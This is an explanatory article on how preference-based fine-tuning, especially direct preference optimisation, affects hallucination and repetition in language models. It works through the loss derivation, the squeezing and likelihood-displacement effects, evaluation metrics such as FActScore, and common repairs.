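# Preference-based fine-tuning and hallucination in language models

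## What are hallucination, repetition and preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and adjust it to make the better kind of answer more probable relative to the worse kind. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers also use such training to reduce hallucination, where the output is false or has no support in the material the user supplied, and degeneration, where the output repeats the same words over and over. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 0.5 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The leading commercial systems are probably far larger,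 so these results may not hold for them.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, appends it and runs the network again, until it picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in a form equivalent to this:

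π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens and π is the model. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −10.5 in this case), and call the result the answer's log-probability.

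The rule for picking tokens also affects the text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the continuation with the highest total probability. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Suppose that after "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" a model gives Riyadh a probability of 0.7, Jeddah 0.2 and Dammam 0.1. Greedy decoding always produces Riyadh, while sampling at temperature 1 produces a wrong city 30% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises Riyadh to about 0.91. None of these methods changes the model itself, so if training had given Jeddah the 0.7 instead, a low temperature would make the wrong answer more frequent.

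Training sets those probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token. This gives it broad knowledge but makes it a poor assistant, because continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this mismatch as the reason for the later stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Preference tuning then starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference model against which DPO measures change. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates new answers and receives a reward when an automatic check passes. *OLMo-Detect*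 (2026) describes that check as a deterministic rule that replaces the learned scoring model of older methods.

Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, is a current example. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its instruction-following version went through pretraining, two further rounds of training on text, SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO and finally RLVR. So preference tuning often comes between other stages that also try to correct a model's answers.

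### What goes wrong in the output

Hallucination covers two kinds of failure. One is a factual error, a statement that is false about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The other is an unfaithful output, which the input does not support. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage stating that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. When asked for the harms, it answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That answer may well be true, but it is a hallucination because the passage does not mention recycling. Conversely, a summary can be faithful to a source that is wrong. Checking for factual errors requires knowledge of the world, but faithfulness can be checked by comparing the output with the input.

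Definitions of hallucination vary a good deal between papers, so two papers that both report a fall in hallucination may have measured different things. Alansari and Luqman also count ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic as failures of faithfulness. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

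Degeneration is easier to recognise. The name comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to bland and incoherent text as well as to repetitive loops. Later work on preference tuning mostly targets the loops. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, in which a model was continuing a passage about a crater near the Moon's south pole. The model wrote one sentence on the crater's age, then repeated this sentence word for word, over and over: "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." In such a loop the model never picks the end-of-text token, so the output often continues until it reaches the length limit.

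The model stays in the loop because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Xu and colleagues explain this self-reinforcement with the sentence "I love oranges." The model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The longer text already contains "I love" followed by "oranges", and copying what came last time is a simple and usually good way to predict text, since real documents often repeat names and set phrases. A third "I love" has two earlier examples to copy from and a fourth has three, so the probability rises with nearly every repetition until it levels off. It rises faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones greedy decoding selects.

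A repetition loop becomes harder to escape as each token becomes more likely to follow the pattern. Suppose a model is repeating a 13-token sentence and the software samples each token. If each token has a 0.9 chance of following the pattern, the chance of another full repetition is about 25%. It rises to 88% at 0.99 per token and 99% at 0.999. Greedy decoding doesn't sample, so the loop continues for as long as the copied token remains the most likely one.

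Researchers disagree about what causes repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts the explanations into two families. In one, the cause is repetition in the training text. In the other, it is the mechanisms inside the trained network, in particular induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. The two are compatible, since training text shapes the heads. There may also be more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise after ordinary prose with loops triggered by a repetitive prompt, and found that the two kinds depend partly on different components, even though confidence rises in both.

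Repetition became less of a problem as models grew and instruction data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observe the same growth in confidence in these models. They call a higher temperature a stopgap because it makes other tokens more likely to be sampled but leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

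Researchers mostly study repetition and hallucination separately, but there is at least one link between them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Ivgi and colleagues in which models moved from correct facts to hallucinations and then to repetition as their uncertainty grew.

### Why example answers are not enough

The obvious remedy for bad answers is to train on good ones, which is what SFT does. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

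L_SFT = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

with the sum running over the tokens of the example answer. Every term rewards a higher probability for a token of that answer. No term contains a bad answer, so a false claim or a loop adds nothing to the loss however probable it is.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the example answer. Because probabilities add up to one, this lowers the probability of the alternatives, but only at the positions along that answer and regardless of quality, so a good synonym becomes less likely just as a wrong date does. The same parameters produce all answers, so an adjustment that favours one answer tends to favour others that resemble it, such as a biography that has the wrong birth year but shares almost every token with the correct one. The central criticism of SFT in *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) is that, without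 a penalty for rejected answers, their probability rises along with that of the chosen ones.

Good example answers also contain hardly any loops, so SFT almost never trains the model on the situation that needs correcting, the point just after a sentence has appeared twice. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) build models that transcribe scanned documents. In *DharmaOCR*, they turned to preference tuning because, in their account, likelihood training alone does not consistently remove loops.

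SFT may even encourage false statements. It trains the model to answer every example, including those whose facts it did not learn in pretraining, which could teach it to answer even when it lacks the facts. Kaplan and colleagues consider this explanation, but their experiments suggest that the main cause is that learning new facts disturbs similar facts already stored.

### Preference pairs and who judges them

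A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The rejected answer gives the loss an explicit bad example, which the SFT loss lacks. For the plastics passage, the chosen answer could name harm to marine life and the rejected one could bring up recycling. The answers may be sampled from the model being trained (on-policy data) or come from people or other models (off-policy data).

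In the original scheme, people read two answers and mark the better one. This is slow and expensive, so developers often use a large language model as the judge instead. Cardoso and colleagues had a judge score each candidate transcription from 0 to 1000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the required output structure, then built pairs from the scores. For factual errors, developers can use a fact checker, a program that splits each answer into claims and looks them up in a reference source. The answer with the larger share of supported claims becomes the chosen one.

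A simple rule can also decide which answers are chosen and which are rejected. Cardoso and colleagues kept looping outputs as rejected answers whenever possible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an even blunter rule behind part of the Olmo 3 data, where an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters counts as chosen and one from a model with 0.6 billion counts as rejected. This rule relies on the larger model's answers being better on the whole, and nobody checks whether that model was right in a given case.

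A model learns from a preference pair through the differences between its two answers. If both answers contain the same false claim, the pair provides no signal against it. If the judge tends to favour length or a confident tone, training will push the model towards those as well. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the known shortcuts.

Several methods turn such judgements into training. The main ones differ in what they compare and in what they do without:

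- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to people's comparisons, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying far from the reference model.
- DPO skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, widening the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers relative to the reference model.
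- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a gap of fixed size, where DPO's loss always rewards a wider one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, only single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and it can weight the two kinds differently.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model.
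- ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss, so that one stage of training does both jobs without a reference model.

### How researchers count the faults

The usual measure of factual errors in long answers is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023). People or models split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check every statement against a chosen reference source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answers. Min and colleagues developed it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The score measures support rather than truth, so a correct statement that Wikipedia omits lowers it. All statements also count equally, so an error in a minor date lowers the score as much as an error in the person's profession.

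Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the source supports 12 of them. Its FActScore is 12/20, or 60%. If the model then learns to be brief and drops six unsupported claims and two supported ones, 10 of the remaining 12 claims are supported and the score rises to 83%. Having fewer errors is an improvement, but the answer also contains two fewer true facts and no new ones. An answer with a single supported claim would score 100%. Refusing can also raise the score, because prompts that the model declines are left out of the average.

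Min and colleagues note that FActScore measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is supported) and ignores recall (how much of what it should have written is there). They also found that claims late in an answer are less reliable than early ones, so shortening answers can raise the score. A rise in FActScore is therefore hard to interpret without the number of supported claims per answer and the share of prompts that the model declined.

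A hallucination rate is a looser measure. It is the share of outputs, or of parts of outputs, that contain a hallucination, so its value depends on the unit. The biography above has eight unsupported claims out of 20, so its rate is 40% when the unit is a claim and 100% when the unit is a whole answer.

The degeneration rate is the share of requests that end in a loop. Cardoso and colleagues flag a request when it hits the limit on output tokens and also contains repeated stretches of text, so a long page that hits the limit without repetition is not flagged. Pipis and colleagues set no length condition and count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. The cut-offs are conventions, and rates under different rules are not directly comparable.

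Where no reference answer exists, researchers often use a language model as a judge as well. The judge is given two anonymous outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. The share of comparisons a system wins is its win rate. This method is cheap and covers qualities that are hard to count, but a judge without access to the facts can miss false statements that are fluently written. The evaluation can also be circular. If the same judge supplied the training pairs, a high win rate may only mean that the system has learned the judge's biases. Cardoso and colleagues reduced that risk by using a Qwen model to rank their training answers and GPT-4o to compare the finished systems, though two judges can still share a bias.

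## How does direct preference optimisation change what a model is likely to say?

DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, but it does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more probable than before. In many experiments both answers became less probable, and the lost probability went to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either.

### From a reward to a loss

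Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer y to a prompt x is. The older method looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and the answers that π writes. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over π's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π moves probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the model could put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that score came from a mistake in the reward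 model.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

For each prompt x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to one. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best model gives them 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at β = 0.5.

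Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the best model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

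The remaining step connects rewards to people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters and both answers share a prompt, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of the two models, and developers can train π directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

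L_DPO = − log σ(β m)

m = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here m is the margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer than the reference model does.

This derivation describes the best possible model, assuming that judges' choices follow Bradley-Terry. Most of the surprises below arise while training a real network for a few passes over a limited set of pairs, which the derivation does not cover.

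### Beta and the gradient

One training step on a pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

β σ(−β m) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Both get the same weight, σ(−βm). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that this weight is ½ for every pair at the start of training and shrinks continuously as the margin grows. If the margin turns negative, meaning the model gets the pair wrong, the weight rises above ½. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without this weighting, and the model degenerated.

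β affects how soon a pair stops mattering. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 18 has a weight of 0.14, which is still 28% of its initial weight. At β = 0.5 the same margin gives a weight of about 0.0001, so the pair has almost no further effect. A larger β therefore tends to keep the model closer to the reference model, although it makes the first steps bigger because β also multiplies the whole gradient.

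The gradient has a less obvious asymmetry at the level of single tokens. The network gives every token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the effect of DPO on these logits. If a token has probability p, the push on its logit is proportional to 1 − p, upward for a token in the chosen answer and downward for one in the rejected answer. The upward push therefore fades as the token becomes nearly certain, while the downward push is strongest when the token is already very unlikely and pushing it down achieves least. Only the shared weight σ(−βm) limits the downward push in that case.

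### The loss constrains only the gap

The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 20, the margin is −2 + 20 = 18, the scaled margin βm is 1.8, and the loss is 0.153. The loss has fallen by more than three quarters, while the chosen answer's probability has fallen by a factor of about 7 (e² ≈ 7.4).

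The loss depends only on the gap, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 18 and the rejected one had not changed. The loss never reaches zero, and widening the gap always lowers it further. This is one way a model can come to give confidently wrong answers.

Spread over an answer of 100 tokens, a fall of 2 in log-probability lowers each token's probability by only about 2%. Some fall may be normal. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one explanation, which uses the divergence above. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so the reference model already produces answers much like them. If the match were exact, the average of log [π / π_ref] over the chosen answers would equal minus a KL divergence, which cannot be positive. Any change to the model would then lower the log-probability of the chosen answers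 on average. But the match is never exact, and some variants of DPO raise the probability of the chosen answers, so the fall is not inevitable.

Where the probability goes matters more for hallucination. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that probabilities must sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected answers together lose probability, answers outside the training pairs must gain it.

### The squeezing effect

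In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely token, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Saudi Arabia, and each city is a single token. The model gives Jeddah a probability of 0.70, Riyadh (the correct answer) 0.20, Mecca 0.08 and Dammam 0.02. A gradient step of size 1 against one city raises each city's logit by its own current probability, and also lowers the targeted city's logit by 1. A step against Dammam therefore changes the logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98, in that order. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit's change, then divided by the sum of these products.

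| City | Before | After a step against Dammam | After a step against Jeddah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddah (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Riyadh (right) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Mecca (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dammam (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

The step against Dammam correctly penalises a wrong answer, but it makes the model worse. Dammam's probability falls by less than 0.02, while Jeddah's rises by almost 0.11. The difference comes from Riyadh and Mecca, whose probabilities fall even though their logits rise. The total by which softmax divides grew by a factor of 1.75, so an answer's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than 0.56 (the log of 1.75), and only Jeddah's does.

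The step against Jeddah has the desired effect, lowering Jeddah's probability by about 0.10 and moving nearly four fifths of that to Riyadh. So it is safer to use rejected answers that the model is currently likely to give. The model learns little from a rejected answer it would almost never write, and pushing that answer's probability down further can make the model's most likely mistake even more likely.

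Ren explains the mechanism in a later thesis. A token's softmax probability falls if its own logit falls or if the sum of all tokens' exponentiated logits grows, and raising the largest logit increases that sum fastest. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning as a rich-get-richer dynamic, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives it for training with verifiable rewards.

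The example leaves out the chosen answer, and including it can change the result. If the chosen answer has Riyadh where the rejected one has Dammam, and both pushes have size 1, the changes proportional to probability cancel. Riyadh's logit rises by 1, Dammam's falls by 1 and the others don't change. Riyadh's probability then rises from 0.20 to 0.41 and Jeddah's falls to 0.53, so there is no squeezing.

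According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), this cancellation works only while both answers have the same preceding text. Once they diverge, the model is predicting tokens in two different contexts, and a push in one no longer neatly offsets a push in the other. Ren tested whether the squeezing then builds up, using a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicted each token from the one before. Training only on chosen sequences, which were random, made the model's predictions flatter. Adding rejected sequences of the same length made them more peaked, because the upward pushes were spread across many tokens while the downward pushes kept shifting probability to the same few likely ones.

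Only part of this is proved. For a single softmax layer with fixed inputs, Ren and Sutherland prove that one training step against one token must lower that token's probability and raise that of the most likely other token. They also show that the freed probability spreads evenly if all tokens start out equally likely. They use approximate arguments and simulations to support the further claims that likely tokens tend to gain probability, that unlikely ones tend to lose it, and that this effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the targeted token is less likely. For full language models that learn from whole answers, the evidence comes from measurements.

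### Measurements in real models

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six small open models, four from the Pythia family and two from Qwen1.5, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 pairs at a time from two public collections, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer during training, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words.

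During DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, as intended. But the chosen answer lost probability, sometimes after an early rise, and so did the other answers the researchers tracked. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from −130 to −90. The models now assigned much more probability to their most likely next token, whether or not it belonged to a good answer.

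Probabilities also fell faster during DPO when the model had first been trained with SFT for ten epochs rather than one. This fits the theory, since longer SFT sharpens the model's predictions and leaves the rejected answers less likely when DPO begins.

Ren and Sutherland use the same framework to explain two kinds of bad output. In one, which they trace to SFT, the model answers question A with facts from the answer to question B. Each training step on question B and its answer also slightly raises the probability of answer B after question A, because the network uses the same parameters for both questions. In their measurements, this probability kept rising throughout SFT, while the probability of other good answers that were absent from the training set rose at first and then fell. A model might therefore use a phrase or a fact from the wrong training example.

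The other is repeated phrases. As DPO concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, the model may find it easier to fall into a loop.

Both explanations are hypotheses. Ren and Sutherland measured the probabilities of prepared texts and did not count how often a model stated a borrowed fact. In a later thesis, Ren still calls the account of hallucination hypothetical and illustrates it with a model that imports a function called "fscore" from a programming library that has no such function. The model probably does this because people use the name in forum posts. That error seems to originate in pretraining text, so the example is more an analogy for the explanation than a test of it.

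Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely, so DPO lowers probabilities that are high instead of already near zero. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to compare the outputs with those of the usual procedure. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons with either judge, as one would expect of a model that has just learned bad answers. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 60% with Claude. The comparisons left out degenerate outputs, so the win rates don't measure loops, but Ren and Sutherland report that loops were less common with the new procedure.

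A later test in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) was less encouraging. It compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows how each method changed log-probabilities relative to the SFT model. The methods include IPO, which has a fixed target gap, and Cal-DPO, which adds a term that keeps the implied reward near a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
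|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO (their own method) | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Training on both answers first reduced the damage to unrelated answers but did not stop the probability of the chosen answers from falling, so it looks like only a partial remedy. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns judges' preferences and the other concerns probabilities, on different models. The margin is also a poor guide to how likely the chosen answers become. In the table, plain DPO has the largest margin among these methods and almost the largest fall in the probability of the chosen answers.

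The problem is probably somewhat milder in practice than in these experiments. Ren and Sutherland sometimes trained for eight epochs or more, and Mouiche and Bahi for five or six, whereas developers often run DPO for only one.

### When the two answers are alike

Besides the squeezing effect, which concerns rejected answers that are too unlikely, a different problem arises when the chosen and rejected answers are too similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for any case where the chosen answers lose probability while the preference loss goes down. This is benign if the probability moves to answers of equal quality, such as paraphrases, but catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

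A set of experiments reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised "No" and "Never", along with harmless variants of "Sure". Earlier papers had attributed displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability, to long answers, to conflicts between many training examples, or to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. None of these can be necessary, since displacement also appeared with a single prompt, one-token answers and no SFT.

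Before choosing a token, the network computes a hidden vector for the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points that way.

In a toy example with two coordinates, the first stands for agreement and the second for plainness. "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, 0) and "Yes" is (3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), so moving the hidden vector by that difference takes it towards agreement and plainness. The move changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. "No" now leads "Never" by more, which is all that DPO's objective requires, but only the logit of "Yes" has risen. Real training also changes the tokens'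 own vectors, which helps "No" directly, but in OLMo-1B this was evidently not enough.

This mechanism complements the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland's proof keeps the hidden vector fixed and changes only the output layer, so this kind of displacement cannot arise in their setting. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden vectors change, but they treat each one as a free parameter, which is a simplification of how a network learns.

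For longer answers, the CHES score measures how similar the model's hidden representations of the chosen and rejected answers are. It adds up the hidden vectors along each answer, giving H⁺ for the chosen one and H⁻ for the rejected one, and then computes H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖². A higher score means the answers are more similar. In DPO runs on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, chosen answers gained probability when the score was low and lost more probability the higher it was. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

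The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe requests, and used DPO to try to make it refuse more. They sampled two answers per request from the model and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, the refusal rate rose.

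This could matter for factual training, where two biographies may differ in a single date. Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs, and their result on edits suggests that shared wording alone is a poor predictor of the danger.

### On-policy and off-policy answers

The theory of squeezing gives a reason to prefer on-policy pairs. The model is reasonably likely to produce answers it has just sampled, so pushing the rejected one down resembles the step against Jeddah. Off-policy answers are more often unlikely from the start, like Dammam. In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe, both answers were sampled from the reference model, so the pairs were on-policy when training began. Many developers instead reuse public collections of answers from other models. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues advised first running SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the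 data.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar recommendation by another argument. It describes three tendencies of DPO: the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training gradually loses its ability to raise the chosen answer's probability, and probability disperses to answers outside the training pairs. The first two follow from the gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. The gradient for the rejected answer is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one, and this ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

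The ratio is less alarming than it looks, because a network does not adjust an answer's probability directly, and the formula above shows that the two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size. The evidence that probability disperses is stronger, because Yan and colleagues observed it in a small simulation with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers. The probabilities of the chosen answers rose at first and began to fall later in training, while the two answers that never appeared in any pair became more likely.

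"Disperses" seems to contradict "squeezes", but both can be true if the model's most likely output is outside the training pairs, which is common with off-policy data. Concentration fits better where researchers measured the difference in a language model. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, unrelated answers lost even more probability than the chosen ones, while the most likely tokens gained.

Yan and colleagues also tested real models on mathematics, using Baichuan2 with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy pairs, they sampled eight solutions per problem and had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst. For off-policy pairs, they used the textbook solution as the chosen answer and a solution from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as the rejected one. The table shows the share of test solutions to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

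| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs did best in both models. In the smaller model, the source of the rejected answer made the bigger difference, as the squeezing effect would predict, and off-policy rejected answers left the model worse than before. The larger model did not follow this pattern, and fully off-policy pairs came a close second. These results give decent support for the advantage of on-policy data, but less for the squeezing effect as its explanation. On-policy pairs also don't guarantee a good result, since the refusal experiment used them and still went badly wrong.

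### The standard repairs

The most common repair adds a likelihood term on the chosen answer, in effect a small dose of SFT:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

The rejected answer's push stays at βσ(−βm), while the chosen answer's push becomes βσ(−βm) + λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the chosen answer starts with twice the push of the rejected one (0.10 against 0.05). At the scaled margin of 1.8 from the earlier example, it has about 4.5 times the push (0.064 against 0.014). The extra term does not shrink as the margin grows, and it directly penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, though removing similar pairs raised refusals more. However, the term also makes training more like imitation, which brings back the drawbacks of SFT. If people or other models wrote the chosen answers, it also trains the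 model to state facts that it may not have learned.

Meta combined several repairs in Llama 3, a 2024 family of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. According to the technical report, Meta used DPO with β = 0.1 and added a likelihood term on the chosen answers with a coefficient of 0.2. It ran six rounds of SFT and DPO, using mainly recent preference data from the best models of earlier rounds, which kept the pairs close to on-policy. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both answers, so the loss was trying to raise and lower their probability at the same time, and Meta suspected that this conflict caused repetition and abrupt endings.

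On-policy sampling changes which answers the gradient acts on, without changing the formula. Its benefit fades as training makes the rejected answers, which were likely when sampled, unlikely. This is a reason to collect new pairs in rounds, as Meta did.

Using fewer epochs limits how often training pushes down rejected answers whose probability has already fallen. The built-in weight does little to limit this, since at β = 0.1 the margin has to reach about 53 before a pair's weight falls to 1% of its starting value. But training can also stop too early. When Ren and Sutherland compared two, four and six epochs, after SFT on both answers, both judges preferred the model trained for four.

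Other methods weaken the rejected answer's gradient directly. Yan and colleagues gave the two answers separate values of β and lowered the one for the rejected answer. This helped the model write poems to a strict form, but performance declined when they lowered the value too far, and they suggest that training had begun to resemble SFT. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected term by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how likely the rejected answer still is. With their default settings for whole answers, the gate is close to 1 when the answer's typical token probability is well above 0.1, and close to 0 when that probability is near zero. A smaller rejected term also makes the effective margin grow more slowly, so training keeps pushing the chosen answer up for longer.

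*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already applied almost the same idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its "cooling weight" shrinks the rejected term according to the answer's average log-probability per token. Zhang, Cai and colleagues sampled most rejected answers from the model itself and added a modified SFT stage before DPO. They say this stage protects rejected answers from early suppression, but the penalty they print does the opposite, because it applies when rejected answers are too likely.

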